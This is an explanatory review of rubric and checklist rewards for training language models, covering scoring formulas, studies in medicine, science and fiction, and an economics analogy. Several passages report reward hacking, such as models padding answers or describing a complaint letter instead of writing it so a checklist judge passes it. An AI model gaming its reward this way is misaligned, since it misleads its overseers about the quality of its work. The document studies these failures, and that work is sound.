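# Rubric and checklist rewards in language model training: what they favour and why

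## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a language model's answers. One criterion might be "states that the patient should call emergency services", and each usually has a weight for its importance. When the criteria are yes/no questions, researchers also call the rubric a checklist. During training, a second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns these verdicts into one number, the rubric reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely.

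In the past few years, AI developers have begun to train models with rubrics, mainly for tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as medical advice or research reports. Critics object that a model trained this way learns to supply whatever is easy to list and check, and loses qualities that nobody wrote down. Such a tilt, a systematic shift towards some qualities of an answer and away from others, could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

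### Rewards in post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by first training it to imitate example answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable. The reward is the model's only information at this stage about which of its answers are good.

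Rewards for chat assistants have usually come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a separate network that predicts those picks and gives any answer a single score. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method typically takes tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to work out from them what the training aims at. Annotators' habits also affect the score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators, when ranking answers to users who had raised self-harm, favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country.

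Reward models also overfit to surface features such as answer length and formatting quirks, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). If a reward model scores long answers higher, the language model can raise its reward by padding its answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from the quality it was supposed to represent.

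For mathematics and programming tasks, a program can compare the final result with the known answer, or run the code against a set of tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A fixed rule leaves much less room for hacking than a learned score, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

AI judges extend scoring to those requests. A developer prompts a language model to rate an answer, say from 1 to 10, or to pick the better of two. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model supply feedback on open-ended questions in this way, with a vote over several verdicts to make the result more robust. Judges have biases. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe lists a preference for longer answers, for text the judge itself generated,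 and for answers in a particular position in the prompt, among others. Judges also often work without a rubric, and a bare request for a rating leaves the standard of quality unstated. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, defines the judge as the evaluator and the rubric as the standard that the evaluator applies.

Many of the rubric experiments use rubric scores to train the model through an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers (sixteen in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores each one. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average, making answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. Only relative scores matter, so adding 0.2 to every score in the group would change nothing.

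A criterion affects training only if the model's current answers differ on it. If all sixteen answers meet the criterion, or all sixteen miss it, it adds the same amount to every score, and the model learns nothing from it, whatever its weight. DR Tulu is an open model for writing long research reports, and its training makes use of this fact. According to Wolfe, DR Tulu's developers generate new criteria during training, discard those on which every answer in a group scores the same, and keep those with the widest spread of scores.

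### The additive formula

Take a prompt $x$ whose rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. The judge reads an answer $y$ and returns a verdict $c_j(x,y)$ for each criterion: 1 if the answer meets it, 0 if not. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights, so an answer that meets one loses points. The denominator is the highest total an answer can reach, and dividing by it puts scores from long and short rubrics on the same scale. Judging each criterion separately and then taking a weighted sum is additive scoring, which many papers call explicit aggregation.

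HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses the formula in this form, with physician-written criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Accounts differ on how it treats negative scores. In the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), any answer with a negative total scores zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), single conversations can score below zero, and only the average over all of them is cut off at zero. The difference is small on a benchmark but could be large in training, because a cut-off at zero for each answer would give a useless answer the same reward as a dangerous one.

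An exact check is the simplest rubric. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the formula reduces to RLVR when there is only one criterion, its weight is 1, and a program checks it. Rubrics can also combine exact checks with a language model's judgements. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check word counts and formatting, and a language model to assess matters such as tone and depth of reasoning.

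In whole-checklist scoring, or implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer together with all the criteria, weighs them itself, and returns one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this method, with ratings from 1 to 10 rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so a group of sixteen answers needs about 120 verdicts under additive scoring but only sixteen ratings under whole-checklist scoring. However, no one can see afterwards how much each criterion counted. DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from DeepSeek, also generates criteria itself. The prompt printed in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) instructs it to state further criteria suited to the query, give them weights, and then produce an overall score.

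### From fixed principles to generated rubrics

Researchers were using written standards to train models before rubric rewards. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten general principles in plain language. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using a randomly drawn principle, and learned from the revisions. Then a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers trained a preference model on those choices. The preference model supplied the reward, so although the principles were explicit, the assistant still received a single score from a learned network.

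Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, thought such principles too loose. An instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the AI to decide what harm is. Their rule-based rewards break the desired behaviour into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, or that it uses judgemental language about the user. For each proposition a judge estimates the probability that it is true. The researchers multiply each estimate by a weight, add the results up, and add that sum to the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness:

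$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is usually the judge's probability that one proposition is true, though a few features combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". The researchers fit the weights to data rather than setting them by hand. They generate sets of answers whose correct ranking they know in advance, such as a perfect refusal, a refusal with a moralising tone and an answer with the forbidden content, and fit the weights so that the formula reproduces that ranking.

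Other researchers were using yes/no criteria for evaluation at about the same time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed checklists in *CheckEval* because judge models that rated text on a scale disagreed with one another. They attributed this disagreement to subjective criteria and to the scale itself. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, groups TICK, another 2024 method, with rule-based rewards because both reduce each criterion to a minimal statement that is true or false.

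Mu and colleagues' rules apply to whole classes of requests. In July 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* instead gave each prompt its own rubric and used the rubric score as the main training signal. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write the rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Writing this many by hand would have been far too expensive. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with these rubrics.

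By January 2026, rubric datasets had grown. RubricHub, from the carmaker Li Auto, contains about 110,000 prompts with rubrics in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Models first draft criteria with a sample answer in view, which keeps the criteria from becoming generic. Li and colleagues then merge the drafts from different models into one list. Finally, a model studies two very good answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional, since a list that every strong answer satisfies gives no further direction to training. Prompts in writing and medicine have more than 30 criteria on average, about four times as many as in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

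OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. This use is limited to safety behaviour. OpenAI itself raises a mild form of the critics' objection, calling the rules "tricky to apply" to subjective tasks like writing a good essay, and proposes leaving qualities such as overall coherence to human feedback.

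The developers of open models describe their rubric training in more detail. Li and colleagues classify Baichuan-M2 (32 billion parameters), Rubicon-preview (30 billion) and DR Tulu (8 billion) as rubric-based, and trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters themselves. Most evidence on the effects of rubric training comes from open models in this size range, and many of the runs are in medicine or science. These findings may or may not carry over to the much larger systems that companies deploy.

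### Format, content and judge

A tilt could enter through the format of the rubric, through its content, or through the judge.

Format covers how developers split quality into criteria and how they have those criteria judged, weighted and combined. All of that can change while the sentences of the rubric stay the same. For example, a developer can move from additive to whole-checklist scoring, or add a veto, so that failing one critical criterion cancels the points from the rest. Rubicon-preview's developers considered a veto, according to Wolfe. Weights count as format here because they can change without changing the rubric's wording and an experiment can vary them alone, although a weight also expresses an opinion about what matters in an answer.

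A rubric's content is what its criteria require and what they leave out. Many criteria are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. An answer meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or an invented detail. A rubric with only presence criteria would reward inclusion however they were weighted. Format and content vary independently in practice. Chen and colleagues classify rubrics by structure and by content separately, and they name three methods that share a structure but take their criteria from different sources: task instructions, model outputs and outside knowledge.

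Even with a good rubric, the reward can be wrong if the judge gives an answer credit it does not deserve or withholds credit it does. Reliability depends heavily on the model used as the judge. Mu and colleagues compared judges of four sizes against human labels on their safety propositions, and mean accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Errors that fall evenly on all answers mostly add noise, but a judge that is consistently lenient towards certain answers, such as those that mention a topic without fully meeting the criterion, changes what training rewards.

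### The bicarbonate rubric

Gunjal and colleagues print one of their medical rubrics in full. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood has become dangerously acidic. His pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, which measures how much buffering capacity the blood has lost, is −40 mEq/L. In the reference answer, multiplying base deficit, body weight and 0.3 gives 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction can cause harm.

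The two answers scored below are invented for illustration. The short one recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and explains that a partial correction avoids the risks of correcting too fast. The long one states the formula, works through the arithmetic, cites the patient's weight and blood values, and notes that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment. It then recommends the full 780 mEq without mentioning overcorrection.

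| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation steps, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe and needing caution | 2 | 0 | 2 |
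| Fault: gives the full amount with no mention of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 22 (highest possible) | 9 | 9 |

Both answers score 9/22, or 0.41. If they appeared in the same GRPO group, training would encourage or discourage both equally, even though, judged against the reference answer, one is sound and the other could injure the patient.

A lenient judge can make this worse. The criterion on calculation steps has two parts, and the long answer meets only one. It shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780 but never gives an adjusted dose. If the judge marks the criterion as met because the arithmetic is there, the answer gains three points. The unsafe answer then scores 12/22, or 0.55, and training favours it.

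The tie is also partly due to what the criteria cover. None of them penalises recommending 780 mEq. The long answer misses five points for its dose, the same as an answer that gave no dose, and the only fault the rubric lists is a missing warning. Adding a criterion against recommending the full dose would help, but how much depends on its weight. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave to the rubric-writing model allow penalties of −1 or −2, while an essential fact is worth 5. A penalty of −2 lowers the long answer's score to 7/22, or 0.32. If the judge also makes its mistake about the steps, the score rises to 10/22, or 0.45, which again puts the long answer ahead of the safe one.

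The numbers above use the formula that divides by the sum of the positive weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* divides by the sum of all weights, which is 21 here. The two answers still tie under that formula, but a flawless answer would score slightly more than 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* avoided this in its training runs by replacing the printed weights with one value per category (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults) and rephrasing each fault as something to get right, so that avoiding it earned points.

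Under that scheme, mentioning the risk of overcorrection in the bicarbonate answers is worth 0.9 of a possible 5.3 points, whereas omitting it previously lost an answer one point in 22. The short, safe answer earns 2.6 points and scores 0.49, while the long, unsafe one earns 2.0 and scores 0.38. The wording has hardly changed, but the safe answer now wins clearly, provided the judge reads the criterion on calculation steps correctly. If the judge misreads it, the unsafe answer gains 0.7 points and wins with a score of 0.51.

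## The case for splitting quality into criteria

The two bicarbonate answers tied at 9/22 because no criterion penalises recommending the full dose, as anyone can see from the table. If the judge had only rated each answer 6 out of 10, nobody could have found or fixed that gap. Researchers who favour rubrics do so in large part because people can read the criteria, correct a bad one, and check the judge's verdict on any of them.

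Supporters also argue that separate criteria make grading more accurate. They say a single overall score can reward length, polish or flattery without anyone noticing, and that giving one is too difficult for a weak judge, which must first work out what a good answer to the particular question would contain.

### Biases in overall scores

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length affects the scores of five reward models, one of which led RewardBench 2, a ranking of how reliably such models score the better answer higher. Each grade-school maths problem in the test had three answers: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (both under 200 words on average), and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model indifferent to length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with and without the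 padding. One older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models instead tended to prefer the short wrong answer to the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and this seems to have overcorrected. Length still distorts these newer models' scores, but the common complaint that overall scores reward long answers no longer applies to them.

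Other biases were more uniform. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a model could grade correctly, the model favoured the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Scores also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the typical writing of particular language models. The researchers could reduce the biases on length, hedging and answer position by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations, but this did not work for agreement with users or for writing style.

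These faults are in networks trained on preference data, and a general-purpose model that a developer prompts for a rating from 1 to 10 may have different ones. Fein and colleagues did not train any assistants on the flawed scores or test whether criteria remove the biases. A model could easily show the same biases when scoring a vague criterion such as "explains the treatment clearly". The measurements do show that developers don't get a neutral measure of quality just by avoiding rubrics.

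### Gains in medicine and science

To compare rubric rewards with plain ratings, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for 300 steps under several rewards, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge each time. In the simplest version, the judge received only the question and the answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 10. In another, it also received a reference answer. In the rubric versions, it received the criteria written for that question.

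They tested the medical models on HealthBench, where each conversation has its own physician-written rubric. A judge model applies the rubrics, which contain about 48,000 criteria in all, so a HealthBench score is itself a rubric score. They tested the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions scored by the percentage of correct answers.

The best rubric version beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 32. Gunjal and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, and it became the standard point of comparison for later methods, including one described below.

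In the best version, the judge considered the whole checklist and gave a single rating. The headline figures are therefore better evidence for writing criteria down than for adding up separate verdicts.

Part of the gain also came from information rather than from splitting, because the rubrics drew on reference answers that a judge giving a plain rating never saw. Gunjal and colleagues report that in their main experiment, the rubric did only slightly better than a judge with the reference answer. In a second experiment, which used HealthBench's own conversations as training prompts, training on plain ratings produced a model that scored 23.9%, compared with 31.7% for ratings made with a reference answer and 35.9% for rubrics. Adding the reference answer alone thus gave about two thirds of the improvement. But rubrics written without a reference answer still led to a score of 32.0%, so criteria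 helped even without that information.

The evidence about weak judges comes from the same work. The researchers took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had the model o3 write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of different sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. With the rubric, every judge gave the better answer the higher rating more often, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped too, but less.

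The test suits rubrics in one respect, because the instructions told o3 to state a plan for making each answer worse. Every bad answer therefore had a fault that someone could name, and criteria are good at catching such faults. Critics worry about answers that are worse for reasons nobody can quite put into words, which would be a harder test.

Better judging by small models also carried over to training, at least roughly:

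| Judge used in training | Score with plain rating | Score with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The smallest judge with a rubric produced a better model than GPT-4o-mini did without one. But it also did better than the two larger Qwen judges with rubrics, which suggests that differences of a point or so may be noise. The relative gain for GPT-4o-mini here is about 10%, well short of the headline 31%.

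### Checklists from failed answers

Gunjal and colleagues worked in fields with reference answers, which most requests to a chatbot lack. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to derive criteria from the request itself. Four Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each attempted the request, which gave answers of uneven quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read the attempts and wrote a checklist covering the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item. They preferred this method to asking a language model to turn the instruction directly into a checklist, which risks merely repeating the instruction. They used it on 130,000 instructions from real conversations.

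They also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated two answers to each prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both on every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores per item because single scores varied too much. Where a program could check an item, such as the presence of a keyword, they averaged its result with the larger model's score. They treated the answer with the higher weighted average across the items as the preferred one, and trained only on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

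They repeated the training with other ways of choosing the better answer. One used the same judge without a checklist, again with 25 scores per answer. Another used Skywork, a reward model that ranked near the top of the original RewardBench at the time. The table rounds the results to whole percentages.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
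| None (before training) | 77 | 78 | 71 | 51 | 34 |
| Checklist | 79 | 84 | 75 | 55 | 36 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75 | 76 | 70 | 51 | 29 |
| Skywork reward model | 76 | 82 | 70 | 55 | 45 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an AI judge prefers it to an answer from GPT-4. Checklists were the only method Viswanathan and colleagues tried that improved the model on all five benchmarks.

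The second and third rows are close to a direct test of splitting, because they use the same judge. Training without a checklist didn't improve the model on any benchmark and made it clearly worse on some. The checklist run had two other advantages, but neither explains the whole difference. Without the checking programs, it still scored 74% on FollowBench, compared with 70% for the judge alone. Checklists written directly from the instruction give the judge no information beyond the prompt, yet they did about as well as the other checklists on InFoBench and reached 73% on FollowBench.

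The researchers give an example of what the judge missed. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one answer was a correct translation and another was a garble of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100 points. When asked whether the text was Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the first answer 95 on average and the second 0. The automatic check gave both answers full marks, so the improvement came entirely from asking a model more specific questions.

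The comparison with the Skywork reward model is less favourable to checklists. Checklists won on the three benchmarks made up of explicit constraints, as one would expect. The two were about level on Arena-Hard, and the reward model won by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, which narrowed to 41.5% against 37.1% after adjusting for answer length. Specialised reward models also predicted preferences on RewardBench better than checklists in most categories, especially safety. The title claims more than these results support, because a good reward model did more to improve overall preference, even though checklists were the more consistent source of feedback.

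Viswanathan and colleagues also encountered reward hacking. In early experiments, their models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. For instance, a model asked for a letter of complaint might describe a letter that states the problem, requests a refund and keeps a polite tone. A judge that checks the criteria one by one could find each element mentioned and pass the response.

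To fix this, Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. The addition changed the checklists' content but not the scoring method. The researchers wanted each item to cover a single aspect of quality, but this one combines several and requires judging the answer as a whole.

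### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A checklist that catches garbled Spanish is useful early in training. Later, when most answers are competent, the reward has to distinguish the best ones from the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the reward's accuracy matters most in making this distinction.

Their argument starts from a standard result about training that maximises a reward while penalising departures from the starting model. The ideal outcome of such training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ (and rescales so that probabilities sum to 1), where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues place the starting model's answers evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 by true quality. They then suppose that the reward uses the same scale but may put answers in the wrong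 places. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of answers that receive reward $u$. After training, the expected quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

Because of the exponential, errors near the top of the reward range do far more harm than errors lower down. If $\beta$ is 0.1, answers with rewards in the top tenth carry 63% of the weight, and the entire bottom half carries less than 1%. Giving the highest rewards to mediocre answers therefore ruins the result, while confusing a bad answer with a terrible one does almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues computed the outcome for different patterns of error and found that a reward that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the optimum once training had moved the model a moderate distance.

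However, the model treats the reward as a function of true quality alone, so two equally good answers always receive the same reward. It therefore cannot represent padding, which raises an answer's reward without changing its quality. The derivation shows where errors do the most harm, but little about how surface features cause them.

A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to learn what sets them apart, but the starting model rarely produces any. Stronger models can easily supply them, but the reward model may then learn to recognise those models' style instead of the answers' quality. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such answers to a reward model's training data did not make it a better guide, although others have succeeded with up to 20 million. They argue that rubrics avoid this problem because each criterion specifies the feature that matters, so other features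 don't affect the score.

Two very good answers can easily satisfy the same yes/no criteria and tie, so the researchers refine the rubric in rounds. In each round, they score a pool of strong answers with the current criteria and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two. GPT-4.1 then adds or rewrites criteria based on that difference. In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required the answer to state that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

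They tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and additive scoring, then had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On medical prompts, the original rubrics gave a win rate of 21.7%, below the 25.8% from imitating a strong model's answers. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of answers from a varied pool of strong models raised the win rate to 34.4% and the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. Refining them on pairs of merely good answers helped much less.

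Even after refinement, the rubrics often failed to pick the preferred answer from pairs of stronger answers. By Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, judgements between such answers decide the outcome of training. The original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference in 40.3% of these pairs, and the best refined ones in 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures do not show whether the rubrics did better or worse than a coin toss unless the share of ties is known.

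### Diluted criteria

A mathematical argument for judging criteria one at a time comes from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Suppose that a judge compares two stories and that they differ in originality by some amount $\Delta_m$. If the judge considers only originality, its preference depends on $\Delta_m$ alone. If it considers $K$ criteria together, with weights $\alpha$ that sum to 1, its preference depends on

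$$\alpha_m\Delta_m + Z_m$$

where $Z_m$ is the combined effect of all the other criteria. A more original story can lose because its dialogue is weak, and the verdict does not reveal which of the two decided the matter.

Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, which expresses how much a verdict tells an observer, on average, about an unknown quantity. They assume that the probability of preferring one story follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve in the difference between them, equally steep for both kinds of comparison. The information about originality in one overall verdict, relative to one dedicated verdict, is then

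$$\frac{I_{\text{overall}}}{I_{\text{single}}}=\alpha_m^2\,\frac{p_{\text{overall}}(1-p_{\text{overall}})}{p_{\text{single}}(1-p_{\text{single}})}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first story. When both comparisons are close calls, the fraction on the right is about 1 and only $\alpha_m^2$ remains. With $K$ equally weighted criteria that is $1/K^2$. For the 13 criteria in their experiments, an overall verdict contains 1/169 of the information about originality that a dedicated one would.

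The judge in this argument reads the full rubric, so the argument applies as much to whole-checklist scoring, which did best for Gunjal and colleagues, as to ratings without criteria. But the disadvantage of overall verdicts is smaller than the figure of 1/169 implies, because judging 13 criteria separately takes 13 verdicts. With 13 independent overall verdicts, the disadvantage on each criterion falls from 169-fold to 13-fold. There is no disadvantage if the aim is only to tell which story is better overall on the listed criteria, because under the same assumptions 13 overall verdicts are as informative about the weighted total as 13 separate ones. Separate verdicts help when a developer wants to know about a particular criterion or emphasise it in training.

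Rubric Curriculum RL starts training with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. For each active criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, and an answer's reward is its weighted share of wins. Motwani and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. On their main fiction benchmark, the trained model beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained with absolute scores on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. A version that used pairwise comparisons without introducing the criteria gradually reached 69.6%, so most of the advantage on this benchmark came from comparing answers instead of scoring them. On a second fiction benchmark, that simpler version scored slightly higher than the full method.

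The derivation also bears on the critics' objection, because a quality missing from the list has no weight when a judge considers one listed criterion at a time. A judge asked only which story is better could give that quality some weight, even if diluted. Separate verdicts are more precise on the listed criteria, but an unlisted quality improves only if it happens to accompany a listed one.

### How independent the tests are

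Much of the evidence for rubrics comes from benchmarks that also use rubrics. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria independently of the training rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, so a high score there shows that the model did more than fit its training criteria. But a model that got worse in some way the physicians had not listed would lose no points. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the model and to grade it on HealthBench. If the model learned to write answers that this judge scores too highly, its HealthBench score would be inflated too. The HealthBench experiments in *Rubric Curriculum RL* are even less independent. The trained model improved by 14.6%, but Motwani and colleagues built the 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics.

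GPQA-Diamond partly avoids this problem because an answer key decides the score. Gunjal and colleagues chose science prompts to match its subject areas, but the models trained on plain ratings had the same prompts, so the choice of topics does not explain why the rubric-trained models did better. The gain of up to 7% is good evidence that rubric training made the model better at reaching correct answers. It does not show whether the explanations were clear, well proportioned or suited to the reader, because a multiple-choice test does not score them.

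Human readers are the better test of qualities of that kind. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from Motwani and colleagues' trained model and one from the same model before that training, and preferred the trained model's story overall in 70.5% of cases. They could consider qualities that no criterion mentioned, but they also rated each pair on six specific criteria, which may have steered their attention. The comparison shows that training with criteria can improve fiction in readers' judgment, but not that criteria work better than an overall score, because it didn't include a model trained on one.

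The supporters' own experiments look worst when training runs longer. In Zhang and colleagues' medical and financial runs, models trained on the original rubrics reached their best win rates and benchmark scores early and then declined quickly. Refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. When Motwani and colleagues used a fixed rubric for fiction, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not improve consistently. They also trained separate models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion rose steadily for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

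## The case that checkable properties displace the rest of quality

Critics of rubric rewards expect a decline like the one in Motwani and colleagues' stories whenever a reward covers only part of what makes an answer good. Their basic argument doesn't depend on how a rubric is written or scored.

The argument is that some qualities are easier to write criteria for than others. "Names the correct dose" is easy to write down, and a judge can confirm it by finding one sentence. Proportion, emphasis and tact are much harder to specify because they depend on the whole answer and on who is reading it. People and models that write rubrics therefore tend to list facts and warnings. Training then rewards answers that contain them, which makes such answers more likely. If those answers also tend to be badly proportioned, the model gets worse at proportion, and the reward does not correct this.

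Knowing what to omit is an especially clear example of a quality that checkable properties can displace. If a rubric has only criteria for what an answer should include, and the judge applies them correctly, adding a sentence can never lower the score. The model writes without seeing the criteria, so a sentence with a 5% chance of meeting one of them raises the expected reward, even if most readers would be better off without it.

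The argument also requires that gains in the listed qualities come at the expense of the unlisted ones. Economists worked out this condition for employment contracts in the early 1990s.

### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication to drill the basic skills on the test. In a model with several tasks, a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

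In the teaching version of the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. A test measures the first with some random error, and nothing measures the second. The teacher's personal cost of effort is $C(t_1,t_2)$. Teachers get some satisfaction from the work, so they do some of both even on a fixed salary. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

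$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of it. The bonus is smaller when the test is noisier (higher $\sigma^2$) or the teacher dislikes risk more (higher $r$), because both increase the denominator.

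The numerator determines whether a bonus is worth paying. If the tasks compete for effort, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the formula subtracts the value of the thinking skills lost because of the bonus. If that loss exceeds the gain in basic skills, the school may do best to pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly accurate. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the case for a bonus is stronger.

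An invented example shows how effort moves. A teacher divides the week between drill, which the test measures, and writing, which it does not. The cost of effort is

$$C=\tfrac12\left(t_1^2+t_2^2\right)+\gamma\,t_1t_2-m\,(t_1+t_2)$$

where $m$ is the teacher's own liking for the work and $\gamma$ is the degree to which the tasks compete. With a bonus of $\alpha$ per hour of drill, the teacher's best choice satisfies $t_1+\gamma t_2=m+\alpha$ and $t_2+\gamma t_1=m$. In the table, $m$ is 6, 4 and 2 in the three rows, so that the teacher always starts with four hours of each task. An hour of writing is worth three times as much to the pupils as an hour of drill.

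| Relation between the tasks | Drill and writing, no bonus | Drill and writing, bonus of 3 | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete ($\gamma=0.5$) | 4 and 4 hours | 8 and 2 hours | 16, falling to 14 |
| Independent ($\gamma=0$) | 4 and 4 hours | 7 and 4 hours | 16, rising to 19 |
| Help each other ($\gamma=-0.5$) | 4 and 4 hours | 8 and 6 hours | 16, rising to 26 |

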